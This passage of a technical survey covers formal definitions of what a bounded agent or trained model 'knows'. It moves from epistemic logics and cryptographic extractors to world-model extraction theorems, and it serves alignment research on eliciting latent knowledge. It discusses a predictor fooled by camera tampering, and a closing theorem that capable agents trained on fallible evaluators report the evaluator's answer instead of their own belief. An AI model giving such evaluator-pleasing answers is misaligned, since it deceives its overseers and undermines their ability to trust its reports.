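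So far the definition describes belief rather than knowledge, since nothing prevents an algorithm from answering "yes" to a falsehood. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm *sound* if, in every situation where the agent uses it, two conditions hold:

- If it answers "yes" to $\varphi$, the agent has possible-worlds knowledge of $\varphi$.
- If it answers "no" to $\varphi$, the agent lacks possible-worlds knowledge of $\varphi$.

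Whatever an agent knows through a sound algorithm is therefore true. An algorithm that always answers "don't know" is sound but not useful. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm *complete* if it always answers "yes" or "no", and they regard completeness as a mark of expertise. But an algorithm that is both sound and complete answers "yes" exactly when the agent has possible-worlds knowledge, so the agent is again logically omniscient. A bounded reasoner with a sound algorithm must therefore sometimes answer "don't know".

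Deciding whether a query follows from everything in a database can take too long, even if all the statements belong to simple propositional logic. Hector Levesque devised a stricter test that runs quickly when the statements are in a standard format. A database that answers "yes" when the query passes this test, and "don't know" otherwise, uses a fast, sound algorithm that misses some consequences. For most purposes that is acceptable, because the algorithm needs to be complete only for the questions the agent will face.

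Because of this flexibility, algorithmic knowledge obeys almost no laws. Halpern and Pucella show that, for any finite list of statements, some agent's algorithm answers "yes" to exactly the statements on the list. An agent can know that it is cold and wet without knowing that it is wet. If its algorithm is not sound, it can even know a statement and its negation. The only principles that hold for every agent are those of ordinary propositional logic, with "the agent knows $\varphi$" treated as a statement with no internal structure. Duc (2001) objected in *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* that such a general framework gives no way to infer one piece of an agent's knowledge from another.

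Some laws connect algorithmic knowledge with possible-worlds knowledge. Since the agent's state includes its algorithm and data, the agent has the same algorithmic knowledge in every world it cannot tell apart from the actual one. It therefore has possible-worlds knowledge of whether its algorithm answers "yes". But this is information for the designer, and the agent may be unable to compute it.

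The definition does not limit running time either. The algorithm has to halt, but its whole computation counts as one round of the system, however many instructions it takes. A modeler who thinks a computation is too long for one round has to split it across successive states. The billion-year machine has algorithmic knowledge of the book's ending if its knowledge algorithm runs the known procedure before answering questions about the book, unless the modeler decides that a round cannot last a billion years.

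Laws return once one fixes how the agent reasons. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, gives the agent a set of observations and a list of rules for deriving new facts from old ones. His main example is an adversary who intercepts messages but can decrypt them only with the right keys. Suppose the adversary has intercepted three things:

- a message encrypted with key 1;
- the key that undoes key 1, encrypted with key 2;
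- the key that undoes key 2, not encrypted.

Applying the decryption rule once yields the key that undoes key 1, and applying it again yields the message. Without the last item, the rules yield nothing. Each rule translates directly into a law about what the adversary knows, and Pucella shows how to produce a full set of laws mechanically from the rules.

Pucella also keeps possible-worlds knowledge in the same logic, because some claims need both kinds. In "Alice knows that the adversary cannot compute the secret", Alice's knowledge may be the possible-worlds kind, while the adversary's ignorance means that its rules cannot derive the secret. The adversary still knows every consequence of its own rules, however many steps the derivation takes. Pucella's remedy is to choose rules that a fast algorithm can work through, so the limit on effort comes from the choice of rules and is not part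 of the definition of knowledge.

### Putting a number on the effort

Duc made time part of each claim about knowledge. In his logic, $\mathrm{Know}_n(\varphi)$ means that the agent, if asked about $\varphi$, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within $n$ units of time. To do so reliably, the agent must be able to pick a suitable procedure by itself, not just by luck. If the unit is a second, a person might know that 2 × 4 is 8 at $n = 1$ and that 26 × 37 is 962 only at $n = 30$. A second form, $\mathrm{Know}_\exists(\varphi)$, means only that the agent will reach the answer in some finite time.

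An agent that can eventually derive both $\varphi$ and that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ can also eventually derive $\psi$, so $\mathrm{Know}_\exists$ obeys the familiar laws. Those laws can fail for a fixed time limit $n$, because each further line of a proof may take longer to reach than the one before, even when every step is easy. Duc's logic even allows an agent that knows nothing immediately but is still rational, because it would reach every conclusion if it had the time.

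To justify the laws for $\mathrm{Know}_\exists$, Duc assumes that when an agent's special methods fail, it falls back on a general proof search. He also wants agents to estimate from the form of a question how long answering it will take. Artemov and Kuznets credit him with the idea of using complexity theory but find it undeveloped. He leaves open the functions that give the time needed for each kind of question, and as far as they knew, nobody had shown that any procedure could decide which statements are true in the logic. They add that a claim about what an agent can derive in $n$ steps still describes potential knowledge, since the agent may choose a bad line of reasoning or do nothing.

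Limiting an agent's knowledge by a budget does not remove logical omniscience if the budget covers only evidence. In *Budget-Constrained Knowledge in Multiagent Systems*, Naumov and Tao (2015) put a price in dollars on knowledge, using the fees that American states charge for checking someone's criminal record. If John has a record in Florida, where a check costs \$24, and another in Maryland, where it costs \$18, then an agent with \$42 can learn that John has at least two records, but an agent with \$41 cannot. Costs add up along an argument much as time does in Duc's logic. But an agent who buys no evidence still knows every logical truth, because those are true in every world. Since reasoning is free, such an agent would know the factors of a six-hundred-digit number without spending any money.

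Artemov and Kuznets charge for proofs. They do not ask whether one agent knows one fact. They ask whether a whole logic makes its agents omniscient, and they judge it by the proofs behind its claims. Let $C$ be a valid claim that the agent knows $F$, and let $|C|$ be its length in symbols. The logic avoids omniscience in their weaker sense if there is a fixed polynomial $P$ such that, for every valid claim $C$,

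$$F \text{ has a proof of length at most } P(|C|).$$

Proofs may be longer than the claims, but not enormously so. A proof may exist that no one can find, so a stronger version of the test requires a procedure that constructs a proof of $F$ from $C$ in polynomial time.

Artemov and Kuznets use two theorems to explain why they compare the length of the proof with the length of the claim to know $F$, rather than with the length of $F$ itself. For centuries, people could state Fermat's Last Theorem in a line, but the statement did not help them prove it. The Four Colour Theorem has a proof in a form that a computer can check, and this form contains enough information to restore the proof. A claim to know a theorem should be more like the computer-checkable form, so that its length reflects the evidence behind it.

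Ordinary epistemic logic fails both tests, given standard assumptions. In its notation, the claim that an agent knows $F$ is one symbol longer than $F$. If the logic passed the weaker test, every valid $F$, including every truth of propositional logic, would have a proof not enormously longer than $F$. That would imply NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists do not believe. Passing the stronger test would imply P = NP, which even fewer believe.

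The cure is to make claims longer. In one of the logics that Artemov and Kuznets construct, each claim states how many steps the knowledge takes. An axiom takes one step. If an agent needs $m$ steps for $\varphi$ and $n$ steps for "$\varphi$ implies $\psi$", it needs $m + n + 1$ steps for $\psi$. Starting from two axioms, the agent reaches its first conclusion in $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ steps, and combining that conclusion with a third axiom takes $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$. The number counts toward the length of the claim at full value, so a claim to know something in a million steps is more than a million symbols long. Proofs behind such claims have a number of lines roughly proportional to the number of steps, and the logic passes the weaker test when one measures proofs by their lines. (Written in ordinary digits, a million would add only seven symbols, and this argument would no longer work.)

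To pass the stronger test, a claim must also record which axioms the proof uses and how it combines them. Justification logic uses this idea: one writes "$t$ is a justification for $F$", where $t$ spells out the structure of a proof. This makes the claim longer, but the proof is then easy to find.

The test explains why a short claim to know a hard theorem is suspicious, but it covers only statements that the logic can prove without added assumptions. Whether the diamond is in the vault depends on facts about the vault, which would have to be added as assumptions, and Artemov and Kuznets leave reasoning from assumptions to future work. The test also does not identify what a particular agent knows in a particular state. Applying it to the SmartVault's predictor would first require specifying which logic the predictor uses, and it may not use one.

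### Soysal's model

The philosopher Zeynep Soysal approaches the problem through a standard view, associated with Robert Stalnaker, that to know something is to be able to make one's actions depend on it. In her example, Ola knows that adding 2 to a number ending in 2 changes only the last digit, to 4. Ola has never thought about the number 19,822, but if someone asks her what 19,822 + 2 is, she immediately says 19,824, and she could use the result just as quickly to work out a bill.

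Soysal thinks Ola knew the answer before she was asked. Ola had to do a small calculation, but she was already able to answer, and her knowledge explains that ability. If such answers didn't count as knowledge, people would know very little beyond what they happened to be thinking about. Ola may also know that her school has 6,299 students without knowing that this number is prime. She can order the right number of books, but she can't answer if someone asks whether the number is prime. A good definition of knowledge should therefore include what takes a trivial computation to work out and exclude what takes a long one.

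Soysal finds that the earlier definitions get this wrong in different ways. Algorithmic knowledge has no time limit, so a baseball outfielder who needs three hours to calculate where the ball will land would count as knowing it. It also allows an agent whose algorithm never answers "yes", so it does not describe people with ordinary logical competence. Finally, it equates knowing with answering questions, but a good outfielder knows where the ball will land for the purpose of catching it and might not be able to say where.

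Duc does limit time, but he ends up with a separate kind of knowledge for every number $n$, although people seem to speak of only one. Soysal also objects to his assumption that an agent must be able to prove what it knows, since someone can know a theorem by remembering that a reliable expert told them it. A model by the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper has the opposite problem with trivial conclusions. Their agents can come to believe these after a few steps of inference but do not yet believe them, whereas Soysal holds that Ola already does. She adds that the number of inference steps is a bad measure of difficulty, because a fact with a long derivation may be easy to recall, and a three-step derivation may be hard to find among the other possible steps.

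Soysal's own model uses impossible worlds, which need not obey logic. In such a world, "it is cold and wet" can be true while "it is wet" is not. For any set of statements, the model includes a world where exactly those statements are true. This removes logical omniscience, because a conclusion may fail in a world where its premises hold. It also removes every other law, so the model must specify which of these worlds the agent fails to rule out.

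In each world $w$ the agent has an algorithm $A_w$ that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" to a statement, and there is a threshold $\varepsilon$ of a few seconds. Another world $w'$ remains open to the agent, as far as its beliefs go, exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every statement to which $A_w$ answers "yes" within $\varepsilon$ is true in $w'$.
- No statement to which $A_w$ answers "no" within $\varepsilon$ is true in $w'$.

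The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that remain open. For knowledge, Soysal applies the same two conditions but counts only the answers that are correct in $w$. The result, for any possible world $w$, is

$$\text{the agent knows } \varphi \text{ in } w \iff A_w \text{ answers "yes" to } \varphi \text{ within } \varepsilon, \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is true in } w.$$

To prove the equivalence, first suppose $\varphi$ gets a quick and correct "yes". This answer rules out all worlds where $\varphi$ is not true, so the agent knows $\varphi$. Conversely, suppose the agent knows $\varphi$, so that $\varphi$ is true in every open world. Consider the impossible world in which the true statements are exactly those that get a quick and correct "yes". That world meets both conditions and remains open, so $\varphi$ is true in it and therefore gets a quick and correct "yes".

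The equivalence lets anyone decide what the agent knows without mentioning worlds, but Soysal values them because they preserve the idea that learning means ruling out possibilities. They also let the model cover agents that do not speak. On her broader reading, a "yes" to $\varphi$ stands for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if $\varphi$ and its other beliefs were true. If the model had only possible worlds, this reading would bring back omniscience, because acting as if a statement were true would automatically include acting as if its consequences were true.

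Soysal then adds conditions to describe agents with ordinary logical competence. For instance, an agent that answers "yes" to $\varphi$ within $i$ units of time and "yes" to $\psi$ within $j$ should answer "yes" to "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" within $i + j + k$, where $k$ is small. Suppose the threshold for knowledge is five seconds, and Ola needs three seconds for each statement and one more to combine them. She knows both statements, but she may need seven seconds for the combination, in which case she does not yet know it. She is still competent, because she would answer "yes" within the time the condition allows. A chain of easy steps can therefore stop producing knowledge at a definite step without the agent being irrational.

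It fails because recalling the premises also takes time. Ola may quickly reach a conclusion from two facts she already has in mind, yet take too long if she must first retrieve them. Hudson's L-score, by contrast, leaves out the time spent retrieving base-knowledge and counts only the remaining work, so Ola's combination would count as one second rather than seven.

Soysal considers a stricter condition for inferring $\varphi$ from "$\varphi$ and $\psi$", which is that the agent should answer $\varphi$ at least as fast as "$\varphi$ and $\psi$". She admits that people may not meet it. In a well-known psychological experiment, people find it more plausible that a woman named Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. They might also be quicker to accept a combination that fits their picture of Linda than one of its parts.

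Soysal accepts that the choice of $\varepsilon$ is somewhat arbitrary. She follows Stalnaker in thinking that the line between what we know and what we could work out shifts with the context. A more serious weakness is that the formula requires truth only in the actual world. If Ola always says "yes" when someone asks whether London is sunny, then on every sunny day she knows, by the formula, that London is sunny. Soysal presents truth as a minimum and suggests stronger conditions, such as requiring the algorithm to be right in similar worlds too. Halpern and colleagues' soundness is one such condition, since it requires the algorithm to be correct in every situation where the agent uses it.

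### What the choice of formalism decides

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of avoiding omniscience. The first lists the statements that the agent knows. The second requires that a statement be true in all the worlds the agent considers possible and that the agent be aware of it. The third gives the agent a knowledge algorithm, and the fourth admits impossible worlds. In the basic case, the four approaches have equal expressive power, in that for any finite list of statements, each can describe an agent that knows exactly those statements.

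The proof depends on the special case where the agent considers no logically possible world to be possible. In the awareness approach, the agent then considers no worlds at all, so every statement is vacuously true in all of them, and the agent knows exactly the statements on its awareness list. In the impossible-worlds approach, it considers one impossible world, where exactly the listed statements are true.

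If the agent must consider at least one logically possible world, the approaches are no longer equally expressive. Under the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, everything the agent knows must then be true in that world, so it cannot know a contradiction. This restriction doesn't apply when knowledge is defined by a list or an algorithm, because those definitions don't depend on worlds.

The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches differ even more when probability is added. Suppose Alice thinks the chance that a large number is prime is one third. The awareness approach assigns probability only to possible worlds. If those worlds obey arithmetic, the number is prime in all of them or in none, so the probability that it is prime must be 1 or 0. The impossible-worlds approach lets Alice assign one third to worlds where the number is prime and two thirds to worlds where it is not,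 although one of the two groups is impossible.

Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing an approach according to why the agent is ignorant. Awareness suits an agent who lacks a concept, while an algorithm suits an agent whose procedure is known, such as Pucella's adversary. If Alice wants to reason about whether an eavesdropper has read a message but doesn't know the eavesdropper's method, awareness may suit her better, because it records the outcome without the method. For ignorance about primes, they prefer impossible worlds and sketch a way to generate them. For three numbers, they start with the eight combinations of prime and not prime. Only one is possible, and Alice rules out others as she computes.

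Although these formalisms are equally expressive and can describe any list of knowledge, they do not help anyone find out which list is right for a given agent. As Halpern and Pucella say, the modeller still has to explain where the list, the awareness, the algorithm or the impossible worlds come from. This is manageable for an adversary whose rules the modeller has written down, but much harder for a trained network, where nobody has labelled a part of the state as the knowledge algorithm. L-knowledge does not need such a label, because its programs read the state from outside.

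Some of the logics in this section limit time, the length of proofs or the money spent on evidence, but none limits program length. Artemov and Kuznets do count the length of justifications, but these describe proofs, not programs that read a state. Under these logics, an agent whose algorithm looks up a billion stored answers therefore knows as much as one that computes the same answers equally fast from ten lines of instructions. That is reasonable if the algorithm belongs to the agent, since the stored answers are then part of the agent's own memory. If the program is outside the agent, the stored answers may come from whoever wrote it, and a definition needs some way to penalize them.

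A knowledge algorithm also differs from a decoder in its input. It receives the statement along with the agent's data and must handle any statement, whereas a decoder receives only the state, so its author can write a separate decoder for each question.

| Definition or test | What it limits | Who runs the program | Is the statement part of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible-worlds knowledge | Nothing | No program is needed | Not applicable |
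| Algorithmic knowledge | Nothing, but the algorithm must halt | The agent | Yes |
| Time-indexed knowledge | Time to derive the answer | The agent | Yes |
| Weaker proof test | Proof length, relative to the length of the claim | No program is needed | Not applicable |
| Stronger proof test | Time to construct a proof, relative to the length of the claim | Anyone who has the claim | Yes, as part of the claim |
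| Soysal's model | Time to answer, with a threshold of a few seconds | The agent | Yes |
| L-knowledge | Program length plus log running time | Anyone who has the decoder | No, only the agent's state |

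## Knowledge as what an agent uses or what can be extracted from it

The SmartVault's predictor might record the colour of every visitor's hat in a part of its state that no later step of its computation reads. A short decoder could find the record, so the predictor would have L-knowledge of the colours, but it would behave the same without the record. Some accounts of knowledge exclude such idle information and count only facts that an agent uses, or at least could use. Cryptographers instead hold that a machine knows a secret if somebody with full control of the machine could efficiently extract the secret. If an agent's use of a fact always made the fact extractable, people could in principle extract any hidden knowledge that a model's plans depend on.

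### Facts that lower the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. In his reply to Demski, Christiano condensed the informal signs of knowledge he and his colleagues had listed into one criterion: a model knows the value of $X$ when it behaves differently depending on $X$ in order to get a lower loss. He admitted that this was not well defined and said he would love to fix it.

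Camera tampering fits the criterion well. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that first infers what is happening and then renders that as video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will hang a picture in front of the lens, the first stage must represent the picture. A predictor that did not represent the picture would get the video wrong as soon as the picture and the room began to differ.

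Christiano thought his standard requires less of a reporter than Demski's level 2, since L-knowledge includes facts that the predictor never uses. This comparison assumes that whatever a model uses is also L-knowledge at a practical limit, which nobody has proved. He could not rank his standard against level 1, because a model's behaviour might depend on an estimate of $X$ without the model knowing anything about that dependence.

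The criterion is appealing because it might limit the size of the reporter. Christiano told Demski that a correct translation can be arbitrarily complex only in an absolute sense. If predictors grow without limit, so will a reporter a thousandth the size of its predictor, but anyone who has the resources to train the predictor can train the reporter too. The reporter's size therefore matters only relative to the predictor's. He hoped that this relative size was limited, because the reporter should need only a constant amount beyond the part of the predictor that already uses the fact, to account for the human way of describing the world. If so, learning the predictor and the reporter together should not be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

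The constant may be large. In the Game of Life example, the direct translator's running time is not a major problem, because the predictor visits every cell anyway. But the patterns the translator stores could make it far longer than the predictor's short rules, unless the predictor has also had to learn those patterns, for instance because they are common when the world starts.

Hudson also objects that the criterion excludes the facts people want to hear about. Suppose the predictor expects a screen to cover the lens for the rest of the recording. From then on, nothing behind the screen affects the video or, therefore, the loss. By Christiano's criterion, the predictor does not know whether the diamond is still there.

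The strength of this objection depends on where one measures the loss. A feature that tracks the diamond lowers the loss on all the nights when the lens is clear. If the same feature keeps tracking the diamond behind a screen, one could say that the predictor knows where the diamond is, because the feature lowers the loss over training as a whole. But a predictor that has to save computation might learn to stop tracking the diamond once the screen is up. Its state would then contain the thief's route and tools but no conclusion about the diamond. Under the possible-worlds definition, the predictor would still know the conclusion if those facts imply it. Whether it L-knows the conclusion would depend on how much work remains to derive it. On the use-based account it would not know the conclusion, which seems right here.

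Hudson also thinks the criterion could overstate what the predictor knows, since a model can lower its loss with rough rules and assumptions. A predictor that treats every visitor at three in the morning as a thief will do well if most of them are, but that doesn't mean it knows that tonight's visitor is one.

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later tried to make the "because" in the criterion precise. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes to formalise what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, find specific enough explanations for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. If predicted videos usually show a diamond because there is a diamond in the room, a video that shows one because of a picture over the lens should fail that check. People could then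 reject the plan that leads to that video without asking the predictor anything. The post names the search for explanations as the main technical risk, since there is no simple reason to expect it to be tractable.

### Facts an agent could act on

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, defines knowledge by what an agent could do. Let $E$ be the set of possible environments and $A$ the set of actions. A policy is a function from $E$ to $A$, and $P$ is the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact is a function $\phi$ that sorts the environments into classes, such as those where the diamond is in the vault and those where it is not. The agent knows the fact if it can assign any policy in $P$ to each class and then follow whichever policy belongs to the class it is in. In symbols, if $c$ assigns a policy in $P$ to each value of $\phi$, then the combined policy

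$$p_c(e) = c(\phi(e))(e)$$

must also be in $P$.

Suppose a robot guarding a diamond can either sound an alarm or stay silent, and the diamond is either safe or stolen. There are four policies: always sound the alarm, never sound it, sound it only if the diamond is stolen, and sound it only if the diamond is safe. A robot that can carry out all four knows whether the diamond has been stolen. A robot that can carry out only the first two does not know, because it cannot combine them by following "never" when the diamond is safe and "always" when it is stolen.

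If the robot's designers rule out the policy of sounding the alarm only when the diamond is safe, the robot stops knowing about thefts, although it still responds to every one. Garrabrant notes the oddity that an agent can lose knowledge by committing not to follow certain policies. An agent with only one possible action, such as a brick, knows everything because it has only one policy. Also requiring that some available policy treat the different cases differently would fix this.

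Although the definition is abstract, it can account for limited computing time. Suppose the robot has time to work out either which floor a thief is on or whether the thief has a weapon, but not both. It can do everything that a robot told only the floor could do, and more. Yet it does not fully know the floor, because it cannot follow the policy "always call the police if the thief is downstairs, but if the thief is upstairs, call only if there is a weapon". Garrabrant treats this as one of several kinds of partial knowledge.

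By a similar argument, an agent with at least two constant policies can never know its own action. If it did, it could sound the alarm in exactly the environments where it does not sound it, which is a contradiction.

The definition counts unused facts as long as the agent could act on them, so it avoids the problem of the screen. But it needs an account of what an agent "could" do, which Garrabrant says he does not have. L-knowledge offers a rough account, in which the agent could do whatever it would do with a decoder of total below $L$ attached. However, combining two policies takes extra instructions, so a set of policies with a strict limit on their totals will rarely contain all the combinations that Garrabrant requires.

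### Getting a secret out of a machine

Someone who logs in to a computer may want to prove that they know a password without revealing it. In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Proving that a valid password exists is no use for a login, because everyone already knows that one does. The prover has to show that it knows the password, so cryptographers needed to define what it means for a machine to know something.

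The definition uses an extractor, an efficient program that can run the prover, stop it, return it to an earlier state and run it again. If the prover can convince the verifier often enough, the extractor must be able to output the secret. Bellare and Goldreich gave a careful version in 1992. Let $p$ be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier and $\kappa$ the knowledge error, a small probability of success that the definition allows to a prover who knows nothing. Whenever $p > \kappa$, the extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

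$$\frac{\text{a polynomial in the length of the public input}}{p - \kappa}.$$

The same extractor must work for every prover and every secret, so it cannot have a particular secret built in. For L-knowledge, requiring correctness in other situations serves the same purpose.

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol shows how an extractor works. Take remainders on division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat after every 11 steps, so exponents count modulo 11. The prover's secret is $x = 7$, and everybody knows the public value $y = 2^7 \bmod 23 = 13$. With numbers this small anyone can find $x$ by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long there is no known way for an ordinary computer to do so in a reasonable time. One round goes as follows:

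1. The prover picks a random number $r$ and sends $t = 2^r \bmod 23$.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge $c$ from 0 to 10.
3. The prover replies with $s = r + cx \bmod 11$.
4. The verifier accepts if $2^s$ and $t\,y^c$ leave the same remainder on division by 23.

An honest reply always passes, because $2^{r+cx} = 2^r(2^x)^c$. The reply does not reveal $x$, because $r$ masks it, and finding $r$ from $t$ is as hard as finding $x$ from $y$. A prover that guesses the challenge in advance can choose $t$ to fit a prepared reply, but the guess is right with probability only $1/11$, which is the knowledge error of a single round.

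The extractor lets the prover send $t$, saves the prover's state, and obtains a reply to one challenge. It then restores the saved state and sends a different challenge. The prover has already committed itself to $r$, so it uses the same $r$ twice. Suppose $r = 4$:

| | First run | After rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| Value sent, $t$ | 16 | 16 |
| Challenge, $c$ | 3 | 5 |
| Reply, $s$ | 3 | 6 |
| $2^s \bmod 23$ | 8 | 18 |
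| $t\,y^c \bmod 23$ | 8 | 18 |

Subtracting one reply from the other removes $r$ and leaves

$$x = \frac{6-3}{5-3} = \frac{3}{2} = 3 \times 6 = 18 = 7 \pmod{11},$$

where dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, since $2 \times 6 = 12$ leaves remainder 1. An ordinary verifier cannot do this, because it has no way to send the prover back in time. Someone who holds a copy of the machine can.

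As long as the prover can use $x$ to answer challenges, the extractor can get $x$ from the answers without finding where it is stored. This works whether the prover stores $x$ in plain form, encrypts it or spreads it over a million numbers. For secrets of this kind, a prover's ability to use the secret guarantees that a short program can extract it.

This case is easier than the vault for two reasons. First, anyone can check a candidate for the secret by computing $2^x$ and comparing it with $y$, but perhaps no one can check an answer about a diamond behind a screen. Second, the protocol forces the prover to use its secret in a form that the extractor's author knows in advance, whereas no one has designed a predictor whose outputs depend on the diamond's position through a known equation.

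Bellare and Goldreich's definition also ignores the prover's own running time, since each call to the prover counts as one step. A prover that takes a billion years to find $x$ by trial and error therefore counts as knowing it under this definition, although no real verifier could wait that long for the proof. A polynomial limit describes how running time grows as secrets get longer, so unlike the numerical limit in L-knowledge, it can't be used to decide what a single machine of a fixed size knows.

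Possible-worlds knowledge cannot express what these protocols achieve, because $y$ determines $x$, just as a product determines its prime factors. In 1988, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle therefore introduced practical knowledge, which is defined for parties limited to randomised polynomial-time computation and allows a small chance of error. They proved that a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier no practical knowledge of any fact except the one being proved. They extended the result to knowing how to compute something, such as the factors of a number.

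They did not find a formula about knowledge that holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge, but Halpern, Pass and Raman did in 2009. Roughly, their formula is that the verifier knows at the start that if it will later be able to generate something that satisfies a given condition, it can already do so. A related formula covers proofs of knowledge, where the verifier's acceptance has to mean that the prover can generate the secret. Like Pucella's logic, these formulas need both knowledge in the possible-worlds sense, expressed by "knows", and a limit on computation, expressed by "can generate".

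### From a plan to the facts behind it

Demski conjectures that if an agent's plan depends on a fact, the agent has L-knowledge of it at a fairly low $L$. If this is right, then in planning too, any fact an agent uses can be extracted from it. A natural argument for the conjecture is that an agent has to finish its plan in time to act on it, so it cannot spend very long finding out the fact. Its computation must also differ somewhere depending on whether the fact holds, and a decoder could use that difference to recover the fact. Suppose a burglar robot plans to use the north corridor if the guard is asleep and the south corridor otherwise. A very short decoder can read the choice of corridor off the plan and translate it into "asleep" or "awake".

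But suppose the robot goes north if the guard is asleep or the north camera is broken. A decoder that reads only the plan can still tell from a plan to go south that the guard is awake, but it must abstain when the plan is to go north. If the robot instead goes north when exactly one of the two conditions holds, waking the guard would always change the plan. The plan then depends on whether the guard is asleep, yet the decoder can't tell from either plan whether the guard is asleep. Even the robot's full state might not be enough to determine this, since the robot might have a sensor that reports only whether exactly one condition holds. The conjecture therefore needs a stronger sense of "depends", in which the agent works out the fact itself and not merely something correlated with it, but adding that requirement assumes much of the conclusion.

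### Extracting a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that partly connects an agent's ability to plan with the knowledge that can be extracted from it. The environment has finitely many states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. A world model here is an approximation to the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

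The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is a sequence of steps such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. It must also be deterministic. An outsider who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

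$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, an outsider offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot tries a stiff door handle that opens the door 30% of the time. The outsider asks it to try the handle 100 times and lets it choose between two targets in advance. If its first action is $a$, the door must open at most $k$ times, and if it is $b$, more than $k$ times. A competent robot bets on "more" when $k = 10$ and on "at most" when $k = 60$. The outsider raises $k$ and notes where the robot changes its bet. For a perfect robot this happens at 30, the median number of openings, which gives an estimate of about 30%. An imperfect robot may change its bet slightly earlier or later, but a wrong bet would almost certainly fail when $k$ is near 0 or 100, which limits the error.

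This goal has depth 201, since each try takes two steps and the bet takes one. With $\delta = 0.2$, the bound on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{200 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.051.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same formula gives about 0.0035, more than three times the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one that pursues only shorter goals, need not have learned about rare events.

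An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a world model either. Richens and colleagues show that the behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind places no limits on any transition probability. If every action is equally likely to bring about an outcome, any choice is optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%.

They tested a simplified procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. The extraction still worked, and with goals of depth 600 the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The agents planned with explicit world models, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment shows that a model can be recovered from choices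 alone, but not how well this works for an agent without an explicit model.

The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, which makes it useful for L-knowledge. A decoder could contain this procedure, run the agent on a series of goals and answer a question such as "Does the handle open the door more than half the time?" It would abstain when its estimate was too close to one half. If the agent takes $2^{40}$ steps per choice, a search that halves the range of $k$ each time needs about seven choices, or fewer than $2^{43}$ steps. The agent's running time would then add less than 43 to the decoder's total. Writing out the goals is a bigger problem, since 100 tries can succeed and fail in $2^{100}$ different orders. The simplified procedure avoids this by having the agent choose between two sequences, one of successes and the other of failures.

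*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$. It also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The proof needs that limit because an agent that flips a coin between two targets always achieves at least half the best possible probability, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

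Cifuentes's extension to agents that cannot see the whole state is the most relevant to latent knowledge. The theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent, but only because the goals refer to the real states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. He points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The training goals in the SmartVault refer to observations, because the predictor's loss and people's ratings both depend on what the camera shows.

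The theorem therefore supports Demski's conjecture only in part. It shows that competence at a wide range of long tasks requires information about how the world works, and that a short program can extract this information from the agent. But the conjecture is about a particular fact, such as whether the guard is asleep tonight, and perhaps a single plan. An agent can know how often a handle opens a door without knowing whether the door is open now. Richens and colleagues say their result does not show that the agent uses the model for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

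### Why feedback cannot guarantee honest answers

Even if a short decoder for a hidden fact exists, training may not find it. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show which variables influence which. The diagram for a vault would have nodes for the diamond, the camera image, the agent's answer and the reward. An arrow from a variable to the agent's answer means that the agent observes that variable. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy whenever the probabilities in the diagram change, for instance when a sensor jams.

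They distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A truthful answer matches the world. An honest answer to a question about $Y$ gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ stands for its own beliefs, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat y.$$

A football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they mislead him, he is honest but not truthful. But if an agent's observations determine the answer, then under mild conditions a capable enough agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests rewarding true answers as a way to encourage honesty in such cases.

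The trouble is that somebody has to judge which answers are true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own, because that is what earns the reward. Perfect evaluation in training does not remove the problem. The impossibility theorem assumes that:

- the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess;
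- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some elsewhere;
- the training method has no preference among agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

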